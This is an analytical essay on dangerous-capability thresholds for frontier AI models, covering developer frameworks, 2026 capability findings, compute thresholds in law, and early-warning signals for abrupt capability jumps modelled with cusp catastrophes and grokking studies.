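### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last rewritten in April 2025, has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until the company has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

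In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes this wording. The fixed date keeps the threshold from rising as ordinary chatbots improve. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target.

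Under the 2025 text, OpenAI assesses every frontier model it plans to release, as well as internal agents that substantially extend what its systems can do. A major change in how people can use an existing model, such as allowing them to fine-tune it or download its weights, may also require a new assessment. An update or a distilled model may require one too if its capability has risen unexpectedly far. OpenAI therefore assumes by default that an earlier assessment still applies to a distilled model, although it can learn of an unexpected rise only by testing for it.

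OpenAI has also acted before a model crossed a threshold. In June 2025, it set out stronger biological safeguards as its models approached the High threshold. In August 2026, according to Axios, it slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. Acting as a model nears a threshold gives useful protection if ability climbs gradually, but less if the last measurement before a jump looks ordinary.

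Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, uses Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose severe risks without additional mitigations. Under the first version, from May 2024, the company aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. According to its *Frontier Safety* page, the company now aims more broadly for protocols that detect when a model reaches these levels at any point in its life cycle.

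The margin comes from what Google DeepMind (2025) calls early-warning evaluations, and from mitigations applied before a model reaches a critical level. In April 2026 the company added Tracked Capability Levels in some domains. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes these, but objects that the framework still depends on the company's judgement, with little outside accountability.

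Rules of this kind are common but not universal. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Nine developers' policies covered how often to test, and seven covered elicitation, which means trying to draw out a model's full ability before concluding that it can't do something. All three of these companies' policies covered both.

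### The weapons findings of September and November 2026

Claude Opus 5.5 came out three weeks after Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The main reason is that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the tests and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

The finding is therefore only as firm as the one before it. Anthropic reached its judgement on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". It had called the CB-2 decision on the earlier Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Small differences can also add up over successive comparisons. If each model were 10% better than the last, the eighth would be almost twice as good as the first, even though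 each comparison had found only a modest gain. Anthropic partly guards against this by checking each model for the same weaknesses.

In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the system card, quotes the main results. Participants worked for 16 hours on a problem involving either viruses that infect bacteria or rare-earth metals. Thirteen of the 16 people on the virus problem and 14 of the 16 on the metals problem thought they could not have finished in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no plan scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still misjudged which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

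Mowshowitz agreed with the decision and thought it unlikely that such a modest improvement had carried the model over the threshold. But he expected that someone would eventually find a way around the models' weaknesses, producing a step change. He was "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance". He also wanted Anthropic to explain what higher score would have triggered the threshold.

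His doubt is reasonable even if there is no cusp. If a weapons project needs every step to succeed, its chance of success can stay low for a long time and then rise steeply, as with the 20-step question. The Mythos 5.2 results would fit this pattern, since the estimated time saved nearly doubled while feasibility stayed poor. They would also fit a model that gets faster at the easy parts but no better at the hard ones. The scores reported so far cannot distinguish these possibilities.

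Path dependence is also hard to study without a stated score. An experimenter can find a hysteresis loop only on a consistent scale, and a panel's overall judgement doesn't provide one because it weighs different tests for different models.

Mowshowitz disagreed with Anthropic about a third threshold, which concerns the automation of AI research. One sign of crossing it is that AI causes a sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold. METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up research inside the company by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. Part of the dispute may be about what to measure. Anthropic's policy has specified since April that the doubling refers to overall progress in AI capabilities, not to researchers' productivity.

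### Smaller and later models

Anthropic often uses a stronger model to set an upper limit for a weaker one. It cleared Claude Sonnet 5 on AI research because the model scored below Mythos 5 on every automated test. It also assessed Opus 5 partly by comparison with Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 with more safeguards. For models that do not advance the frontier of capability, Anthropic may skip expensive work such as uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a task.

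Relying on test scores is safer than assuming that a smaller model is less dangerous, since models of equal size can differ greatly in ability. But it still assumes that a model with lower scores has less of the dangerous ability, which can be wrong if the tests leave out a skill that model has, or if someone can train it further. In the experiments by Glarou and Jaggi, the model with the worst medical score was among the quickest to catch up.

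A cheaper line of models can change quickly from one release to the next. *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) reports that the model scored 70.6% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, up from 10.3% for Sonnet 5. Anthropic found its cyber abilities comparable to those of Opus 5 and made it the first Sonnet model to launch with cyber safeguards. Under a rule that gave each model its predecessor's status, Sonnet 5.5 would have launched without them.

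A cautious classification sometimes carries over from earlier models to a later one. Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident that Mythos 5.1 passes CB-1, but treats it as passing because it is generally more capable than earlier models the company had already put in that category. The classification therefore depends partly on earlier ones, and a model with the same scores might have stayed below the threshold if it had been tested first.

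### Compute thresholds in law

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. This rule uses compute as a proxy for ability. The European Commission can also decide that a model below that figure qualifies, based on factors such as its benchmark results or number of users.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. It places its heaviest duties on developers that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which take effect at the start of 2027, place similar duties on large developers.

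California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and lets them define the capability thresholds in it. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May that applies parts of its existing policy to SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. Anthropic has a similar document.

SB 53 adds the compute of any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification to that of the original training run, so a model derived from a frontier model by such changes keeps the original model's total. Because the total can only grow, unlearning would not bring the model back below the threshold, and pruning probably would not either. It is less clear how the statute treats a small model trained from random weights on a large model's answers, because it does not mention distillation and the small model is not obviously a modification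 of the large one.

In the EU, compute used for fine-tuning and generating synthetic data counts towards a model's total. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties, as a rule of thumb, only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original.

DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter distilled model shows that a large change in ability can take little compute. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so training the original Qwen2.5 model on 18 trillion tokens took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below both thresholds. Three passes through the distillation examples, at an estimated 1.6 billion tokens a pass, took about 9 × 10²⁰, or 0.03% as much. The distillation would have needed more than a thousand times as much compute to meet the EU's one-third criterion for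 modifications.

Compute has practical advantages as a legal criterion. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and a regulator does not need to agree with the developer about what a test score means. It works best for deciding which models to examine more closely.

### How a finding can change

Anthropic makes a separate finding for each model, so a later model can receive a lower classification than an earlier one. It judged that Sonnet 5 could give limited help with chemical and biological attacks to people otherwise incapable of them, after it had already treated more capable models as reaching CB-1. That judgment came from testing a different model, not from reducing the ability of a model above the threshold and declaring it safe.

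Safeguards can also loosen without any fall in ability. Fable 5.1 has stronger cyber skills than Fable 5, but Anthropic lets all Fable 5.1 users search source code for vulnerabilities, as it does with Opus 5. And once strong safeguards are in place, Anthropic may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed the threshold. This is sensible if the aim is to control present risk, but it leaves less evidence for anyone who later argues that a model is below the threshold.

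A developer can change the threshold itself. In May 2026, Anthropic revised its definition of CB-2 to more closely match the danger it had in mind. Such a revision could reverse a finding even if the model hasn't changed, so anyone comparing findings over time has to check which definition applied.

Under EU law, a provider whose model exceeds 10²⁵ operations can argue that the model nevertheless poses no systemic risk. If the Commission has designated a model on its own initiative, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but must give new, detailed and objective reasons.

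## Setting, testing and lifting a threshold when the path may matter

A developer who sets a dangerous-capability threshold has to decide what score triggers safeguards, how often to test, and when to remove the safeguards. The right answers depend on how the capability grows.

### Four ways an ability can grow

| How the ability grows | Where to place the alarm | How often to test | What a clean result on a smaller model shows | Whether scaling back helps |
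|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothly | A margin below the danger level | Often enough that the ability can't cross the margin between tests | The next model up is probably only a little more capable | Yes |
| In a steep but reversible jump | On a finer measure, such as accuracy on single steps | More often as the finer measure rises | Little about the next model up | Yes, once below the steep part |
| In a jump that depends on the seed | On each model, and on the share of small runs that succeed | Every finished model, with checkpoints during training | This network lacks the ability, but others of its size may have it | Only by lowering the odds |
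| With hysteresis | Well before the fold | At intervals shorter than the gap between the alarm and the fold | Nothing about a small model made from a larger one | Only beyond the second fold |

The cusp model can illustrate three of these cases. Let x be the ability, a whatever the developer scales up, and x = 0.5 the level at which the ability becomes dangerous. The numbers are not calibrated to any AI system. Suppose the alarm sounds at x = 0. With b = −1, the ability grows smoothly, and a has to rise by another 0.625 after the alarm before the ability is dangerous. With b = −0.01, the curve is steeper, and a has to rise by only 0.13. With b = 3, the alarm gives no advance warning, because x jumps from −1 to 2 without stopping at 0.

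When a jump depends on the seed, going back to a stored model that has already passed the tests is safer than training a new, smaller one. Suppose 60% of training runs acquire an ability at one size and 20% at a smaller size. A developer who finds the ability in the larger model and trains a smaller one still has a one-in-five chance of getting it again.

### An alarm before the fold

With b = 3, an alarm has to sound while x is still below −1. The equilibrium equation gives the value of a at which each alarm would sound as a rises towards the fold at a = 2.

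| Alarm level (x) | a when the alarm sounds | Rise in a left before the jump |
|---|---|---|
| −1.7 | 0.19 | 1.81 |
| −1.5 | 1.13 | 0.88 |
| −1.3 | 1.70 | 0.30 |
| −1.1 | 1.97 | 0.03 |

For an alarm at x = −1.3, tests must be less than 0.30 apart in a. If the developer tests every 0.5, the test at a = 1.5 gives x = −1.38 and raises no alarm, and by the next test the system has reached the fold. Testing every 0.25 would trigger the alarm at a = 1.75. The developer also needs time to respond, so if a rises by 0.2 while safeguards are put in place, the tests can be at most 0.10 apart.

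Measurement error reduces the margin further. If the test reads 0.1 too low, the alarm sounds only when x is really −1.2, at a = 1.87, leaving a margin of 0.13 instead of 0.30. A lower alarm level would be safer, but it would also sound for developers who never reach the fold. An alarm at x = −1.7 would sound for anyone who scaled past a = 0.19, even if they stopped at a = 1.

All this assumes that the developer knows roughly where the fold is. Nobody knows this for a frontier ability, so the developer has to base the alarm level on smaller models that have already jumped, or guess.

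### Separate levels for imposing and lifting safeguards

Suppose the developer applies safeguards whenever scale, a, is above 1.70. The system jumps at a = 2, and the developer then scales it back to a = 1. The rule lifts the safeguards, but the system is still in the high state, with x at about 1.88. With hysteresis, a rule based on scale should impose safeguards at 1.70 and lift them only after a falls below −2, where the high state disappears.

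A rule based on x would avoid this mistake, since 1.88 is far above any of the alarm levels. It would still work better with two levels, because test scores are noisy. If x stays at −1.3 and the alarm is also at −1.3, the developer will impose the safeguards after about half the tests and lift them after the other half. If the developer instead lifts them only below −1.5, an accidental lift would require a test error of 0.2, which is four standard deviations if the standard deviation is 0.05. The lower level also leaves more room before the fold, 0.88 instead of 0.30.

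Test scores can also miss an ability that a little retraining would restore, as with the unlearned model in Glarou and Jaggi's experiments. A low score alone is therefore a weak reason to lift safeguards on a model that once had a dangerous ability.

The drawback of separate levels is that safeguards stay on when nobody needs them. With b = −1, the ability falls below the danger level as soon as a drops to 0.625. A rule that waited for a = −2 would keep the safeguards on for another 2.6 units, harming legitimate users such as biologists whose questions the model refuses. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If lifting safeguards wrongly does 50 times as much harm as keeping them needlessly, the developer should keep them until the chance that the ability remains is below about 2%.

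The strict rule is less burdensome if it covers only models derived from a more capable one. A small network trained from random weights on ordinary data has no earlier state to carry over, so the developer can judge it by its own test results.

### Slow recovery as a warning

Slow recovery, one of the catastrophe flags, may warn of a fold when a test score does not. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025) explains that a system's response to noise gives information about the stability of its equilibrium. In the cusp model, the recovery rate is the second derivative of the potential, 3x² − b.

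| a, with b = 3 | x in the low state | Recovery rate | Time for a disturbance to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.73 | 6 | 0.12 |
| 1 | −1.53 | 4.0 | 0.17 |
| 1.9 | −1.18 | 1.16 | 0.60 |
| 1.99 | −1.06 | 0.35 | 2.0 |

An experimenter can use these rates to estimate where the fold is. Near a fold, the square of the recovery rate falls almost linearly as a rises. The rate is 2.75 at a = 1.5 and 2.08 at a = 1.7, and a line through the two squares reaches zero at a = 1.97, close to the true fold at 2.

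*Ruelle–Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* (2026) lists three assumptions on which warnings based on slowing depend: the system rests at a fixed point, the slowing shows up in the quantity being measured, and a loss of stability, not noise, ends the state. A network in training could violate any of them. For example, a general benchmark might show no slowing even if a particular skill was close to a fold.

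Noise can cause a jump even when the recovery rate gives no warning. In the earlier example with D = 0.25, the system left the low state at a = 1 after about 44 units of time on average, although its recovery rate there was still 4.0. *Probability of noise- and rate-induced tipping* (2016) notes that researchers dispute whether early-warning signals are useful for jumps caused purely by noise, because the system does not approach a fold.

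The speed of a change can also cause a jump. *Tipping points in open systems* (2011) sorts abrupt changes by cause. In one kind, conditions change too fast for the system to keep up with its moving equilibrium, and the system can jump without reaching a fold. *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals* (2021) reports that when there is a fold, changing the control parameter at a finite speed delays the jump past the predicted point, but noise makes the actual point vary widely. A developer should therefore not count on the delay as extra time.

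Slow recovery can also be a false alarm. With b = −0.01 and a = 0, the system has one stable state and no jump, yet its recovery rate is only 0.01, far slower than at a = 1.99 in the example with b = 3. Recovery is slow wherever the valley is flat, including where the curve is steep but reversible.

The warning also requires following a single system, but successive frontier models are usually separate networks. A developer could instead follow one network while slowly changing a control parameter such as weight decay.

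### Whether a first-order transition gives any warning

Based on their copying network, Lavie and colleagues argue that the first-order transition in softmax attention has no precursor, so nobody can predict its onset from observable quantities. In linear attention, they say, the transition is second-order, and fluctuations grow as it approaches.

This result differs from the table of recovery rates because the two assume different rules for when a system jumps. Lavie and colleagues' theory in effect follows the Maxwell rule, and they note in their appendix that the old minimum can still be stable when the system jumps. In the cusp model with b = 3, the Maxwell rule puts the jump at a = 0. The recovery rate in the low state falls only from 7.6 at a = −1 to 6 at a = 0, so recovery has hardly slowed when the system jumps. A system that follows the delay rule stays in the low state until a =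 2, and by then its recovery rate has dropped almost to zero.

A system is more likely to jump early and without warning when noise is strong or the control parameter changes slowly. With weak noise and a faster change, the jump tends to come later, and slow recovery from small disturbances can be an advance sign of it. The same conditions also produce a wide hysteresis loop.

Theory can sometimes predict such a jump, so calling it unpredictable is also too strong. Lavie and colleagues calculated from their equations that the jump would come at about 300 training sequences, and it did. Someone who knows the potential can watch the difference in depth between the minima shrink even while the system's behaviour gives no sign of the jump. But nobody has such equations for a frontier model.

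### Warning signals in small language models

Part of a mechanism can form before the ability that needs it. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) used this to predict when small transformers would learn induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. Induction requires an attention head that attends to the previous token, and Howe's alarm went off when the strength of such a head reached 0.10.

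Howe trained 30 networks that differed only in their seeds. They learned induction after 5,650 to 7,400 steps. The alarm came a median of 975 steps earlier, or about 15% of training. Networks with earlier alarms almost always learned induction earlier (rank correlation 0.977). An alarm based on training loss ranked the networks equally well but came only 50 steps ahead, when the jump was already under way. With the rule fixed in advance, the forecast intervals contained the actual time in all 10 new runs with a wider network and sparser repetition, and in 9 of 10 with a different artificial language.

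Howe also tested for false alarms on networks that could never learn induction, either because their training text had no repetition or because they had only one layer. None of them set off the alarm. But in another artificial language, where attending to the previous token was useful even without induction, the alarm went off in all 10 networks that could not learn induction. Howe removed these false alarms by also requiring a slight improvement in copying behaviour. The combined alarm gave a median warning of 1,900 steps.

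Halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the 975-step lead. Across 80 runs, multiplying the step at which the alarm sounded by about 1.19 predicted when the ability would arrive better than adding 975 steps did.

Howe's warning sign was the kind of copying head that Lavie and colleagues studied. Its appearance can warn of induction, but that does not solve the problem of predicting the head. The method also requires knowing which mechanism an ability needs, which researchers know for induction but not for planning a cyberattack.

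### Warning signals for grokking

Several 2026 papers propose signals that appear before grokking. They generally show that a change is coming more reliably than they show when.

*ILDR* (Golwala, 2026) describes an early alarm for grokking. It divides the distance between a network's internal representations of different answers by the variation among its representations of the same answer, and the alarm sounds when this ratio reaches 2.5 times its earlier value. On modular multiplication, the alarm came 500 to 1,300 steps before grokking with all eight random seeds. The total size of the weights changed only after grokking, and a signal based on slow changes in the gradient came before grokking with three seeds and after it with five. The alarm's lead varied by task, from 400 steps for one simple operation to 14,800 for combining permutations. The alarm also requires test questions with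 known answers, so a developer would already have to know which ability to look for.

*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) measures whether the order of two training updates matters. Xu trains a model on batch A and then B, restarts from the same weights with the order reversed, and compares the results. A large difference means the loss surface is strongly curved. On SCAN, a task that turns commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, 12 of 13 runs grokked, and a warning signal appeared beforehand in 11 of those.

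The timing of this warning does not reliably predict when grokking will occur. On a task about nested brackets, three runs with the same settings gave alarms at steps 1,000, 9,000 and 13,500. They grokked at steps 44,000, 32,000 and 29,000 respectively, so the run with the earliest alarm grokked last. In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (Xu, 2026), the average time between warning and grokking for networks learning two operations was 70% of the time to grokking at a weight decay of 0.1, but only 5% at 0.5.

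Xu's evidence on false alarms is also weak. The paper on SCAN and brackets reports no false positives because none of six control runs grokked. But a false positive is an alarm in a run that never groks, so the claim depends on whether any of the controls set off the alarm. Xu also cites earlier controls that never grokked although their curvature grew 30- to 50-fold. Growth of that size would meet at least the first of the alarm's two conditions, which are a tenfold rise and a minimum value of 20.

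Pandey (2026), in *Thermodynamic Weight Decay*, found a similar result for the variance of attention scores. It peaked before grokking with all 10 seeds, an average of 2,400 epochs earlier, but the time of the peak had almost no correlation with the time of grokking (r = −0.10). Without a check that the network had memorised its training examples, Pandey's detectors fired at epoch 16 in response to noise from the random starting weights.

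None of these results shows that the signals would warn of hysteresis. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) points out that a long delay and a sharp reorganisation do not establish the order of a transition. Yang's *Feature Lottery?* (2026) presents an early-warning signal for changes in which structure grows continuously from zero, as in a second-order transition. This is also the case in which Lavie and colleagues expect a warning.

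Changing the training method can disable an alarm. In Howe's experiments on grokking, one detector combined several signals and gave a median warning of 10,400 steps with few false alarms. When Howe changed the training so that weight size no longer tracked progress, the detector stopped working, because it had relied on weight size to rule out false alarms. A simpler detector still gave 16,400 steps of warning, but was more prone to false alarms. Frontier developers change their methods with every generation of models, so they would have to recheck such detectors each time.

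### Forecasts from smaller models

Fine-tuning can reveal how close a smaller model is to acquiring an ability. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that models which performed at chance when given a few examples could do better than chance after training on the task. More fine-tuning data moved the point of improvement to even weaker models. They measured this point by pre-training loss and fitted

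loss at which the ability appears = k × (log D)^α + C

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples and k, α and C are constants. Setting D to the few examples in an ordinary prompt gives a forecast for models without fine-tuning.

Snell and colleagues fitted the formula to checkpoints of a 3-billion model and tested it on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four benchmarks, the forecast was within 0.1 of the true loss. They then left out the later checkpoints to see how early the method would have worked.

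| Benchmark | Subject | How far ahead the forecast worked, in compute |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | General knowledge | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | Grammar | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday reasoning | 1.9 times |

Anthropic's original policy called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute. The MMLU forecast would just span that interval, while the CommonsenseQA forecast would cover less than half of it on a logarithmic scale. Snell and colleagues also predicted that models like Llama 2 would begin to solve harder programming problems at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but they had no model to check this against.

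The forecasting method of Snell and colleagues assumes that models with the same pre-training loss have the same abilities. This held for the model sizes they compared, even after fine-tuning, which is some evidence against a lasting effect of size on these tasks. But they warn that the forecasts may not transfer to models trained by distillation, or to agents that must combine many skills. Path dependence would cause the most trouble in derived models, where the method is least tested.

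Later methods try to detect weak abilities directly. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes PassUntil, which estimates very small chances of success, and rBridge, which uses a stronger model's reasoning to decide which tokens matter most in a small model's loss. PassUntil suits steep reversible jumps. If a model gets each of 20 steps right 70% of the time, it completes the task about once in 1,250 attempts. An ordinary test would probably score the model at zero, but thousands of attempts with each model would show the chance rising from one model to the next.

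*Signal and Noise* (2025) notes that on some benchmarks models rise above chance only with large amounts of compute. A small model's clean result on such a benchmark provides almost no evidence about a larger model.

### Practical measures

Testing checkpoints and fine-tuned versions is useful in all four cases. Testing checkpoints can reveal a jump during training, and fine-tuning shows whether a model could easily gain an ability. If Howe's ratio of 1.19 held for other abilities, each checkpoint's step number could be at most 1.19 times the previous one's. Covering training from step 1,000 to step 100,000 would take 27 such intervals, which is feasible for automated tests but not for 16-hour exercises with biologists. A developer could run the automated tests at every checkpoint and hold the human trials only when scores begin to change.

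Recording a model's ancestry takes little work. The record would list the weights the model started from, any teacher, and any filtering or unlearning in the order it happened, along with the highest danger rating of any ancestor. A pruned or distilled model would then start with its ancestor's safeguards and keep them until its own tests justified lifting them. Keeping such records is worthwhile even without hysteresis, because derived models can inherit abilities in other ways. However, training text from the web may contain other models' answers, which no record would capture, and ancestry alone does not show whether an ability has survived.

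Repeating small runs with several seeds helps to tell a chance jump from a steep one. Ten runs that each use 1% of the final model's compute would add 10% to the compute needed. If some runs acquire the ability and others do not, the developer knows that one run without it is not enough to rule it out. If none of the ten acquires it, the ability may be rare at that size or may need a larger model. Fine-tuning the small models may help to show which is true.

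A developer who claims to have removed an ability should measure how much training brings it back. The best comparison is a similar model that never had the ability. If the treated model relearns the subject with a tenth of the data the comparison model needs, most of the ability probably remained. Training a comparison model at frontier scale would be very expensive, so developers may have to use smaller models. The test also recreates the ability the developer tried to remove, so developers have reason to substitute a harmless subject or run the test under strict security. The results cover only the retraining methods the developer tried.

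### Objections

Frequent tests take time and staff, and a developer that pauses for them may fall behind competitors that do not. This is a good argument against using every measure for every model, but a weaker one against keeping an ancestry record or running automated tests on checkpoints the developer saves anyway.

The evidence for hysteresis at frontier scale is also weak. No one has swept a large language model in both directions and found a loop in a dangerous ability, and some of the clearest results in small networks concern abilities that stay lost. Years of unnecessary restrictions would be hard to justify on that evidence. But noisy scores and incomplete removal are also reasons to set separate levels for imposing and lifting safeguards. The stricter rule of ignoring a reduction in scale depends on an inherited state, so developers should reserve it for derived models.

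Danger can rise suddenly even when every underlying ability grows smoothly. Suppose an attack requires four skills, and a model succeeds at three of them 95% of the time. If its success rate at the fourth rises steadily from 5% to 90%, the chance of completing the attack rises from about 4% to 77%, assuming failures are independent. An alarm triggered by completed attacks would not go off for most models before the rise, but tests of each skill would show the fourth improving. Reducing the fourth skill would reduce the danger again, so a sudden rise in danger is a reason to act quickly but is not in itself evidence of hysteresis.
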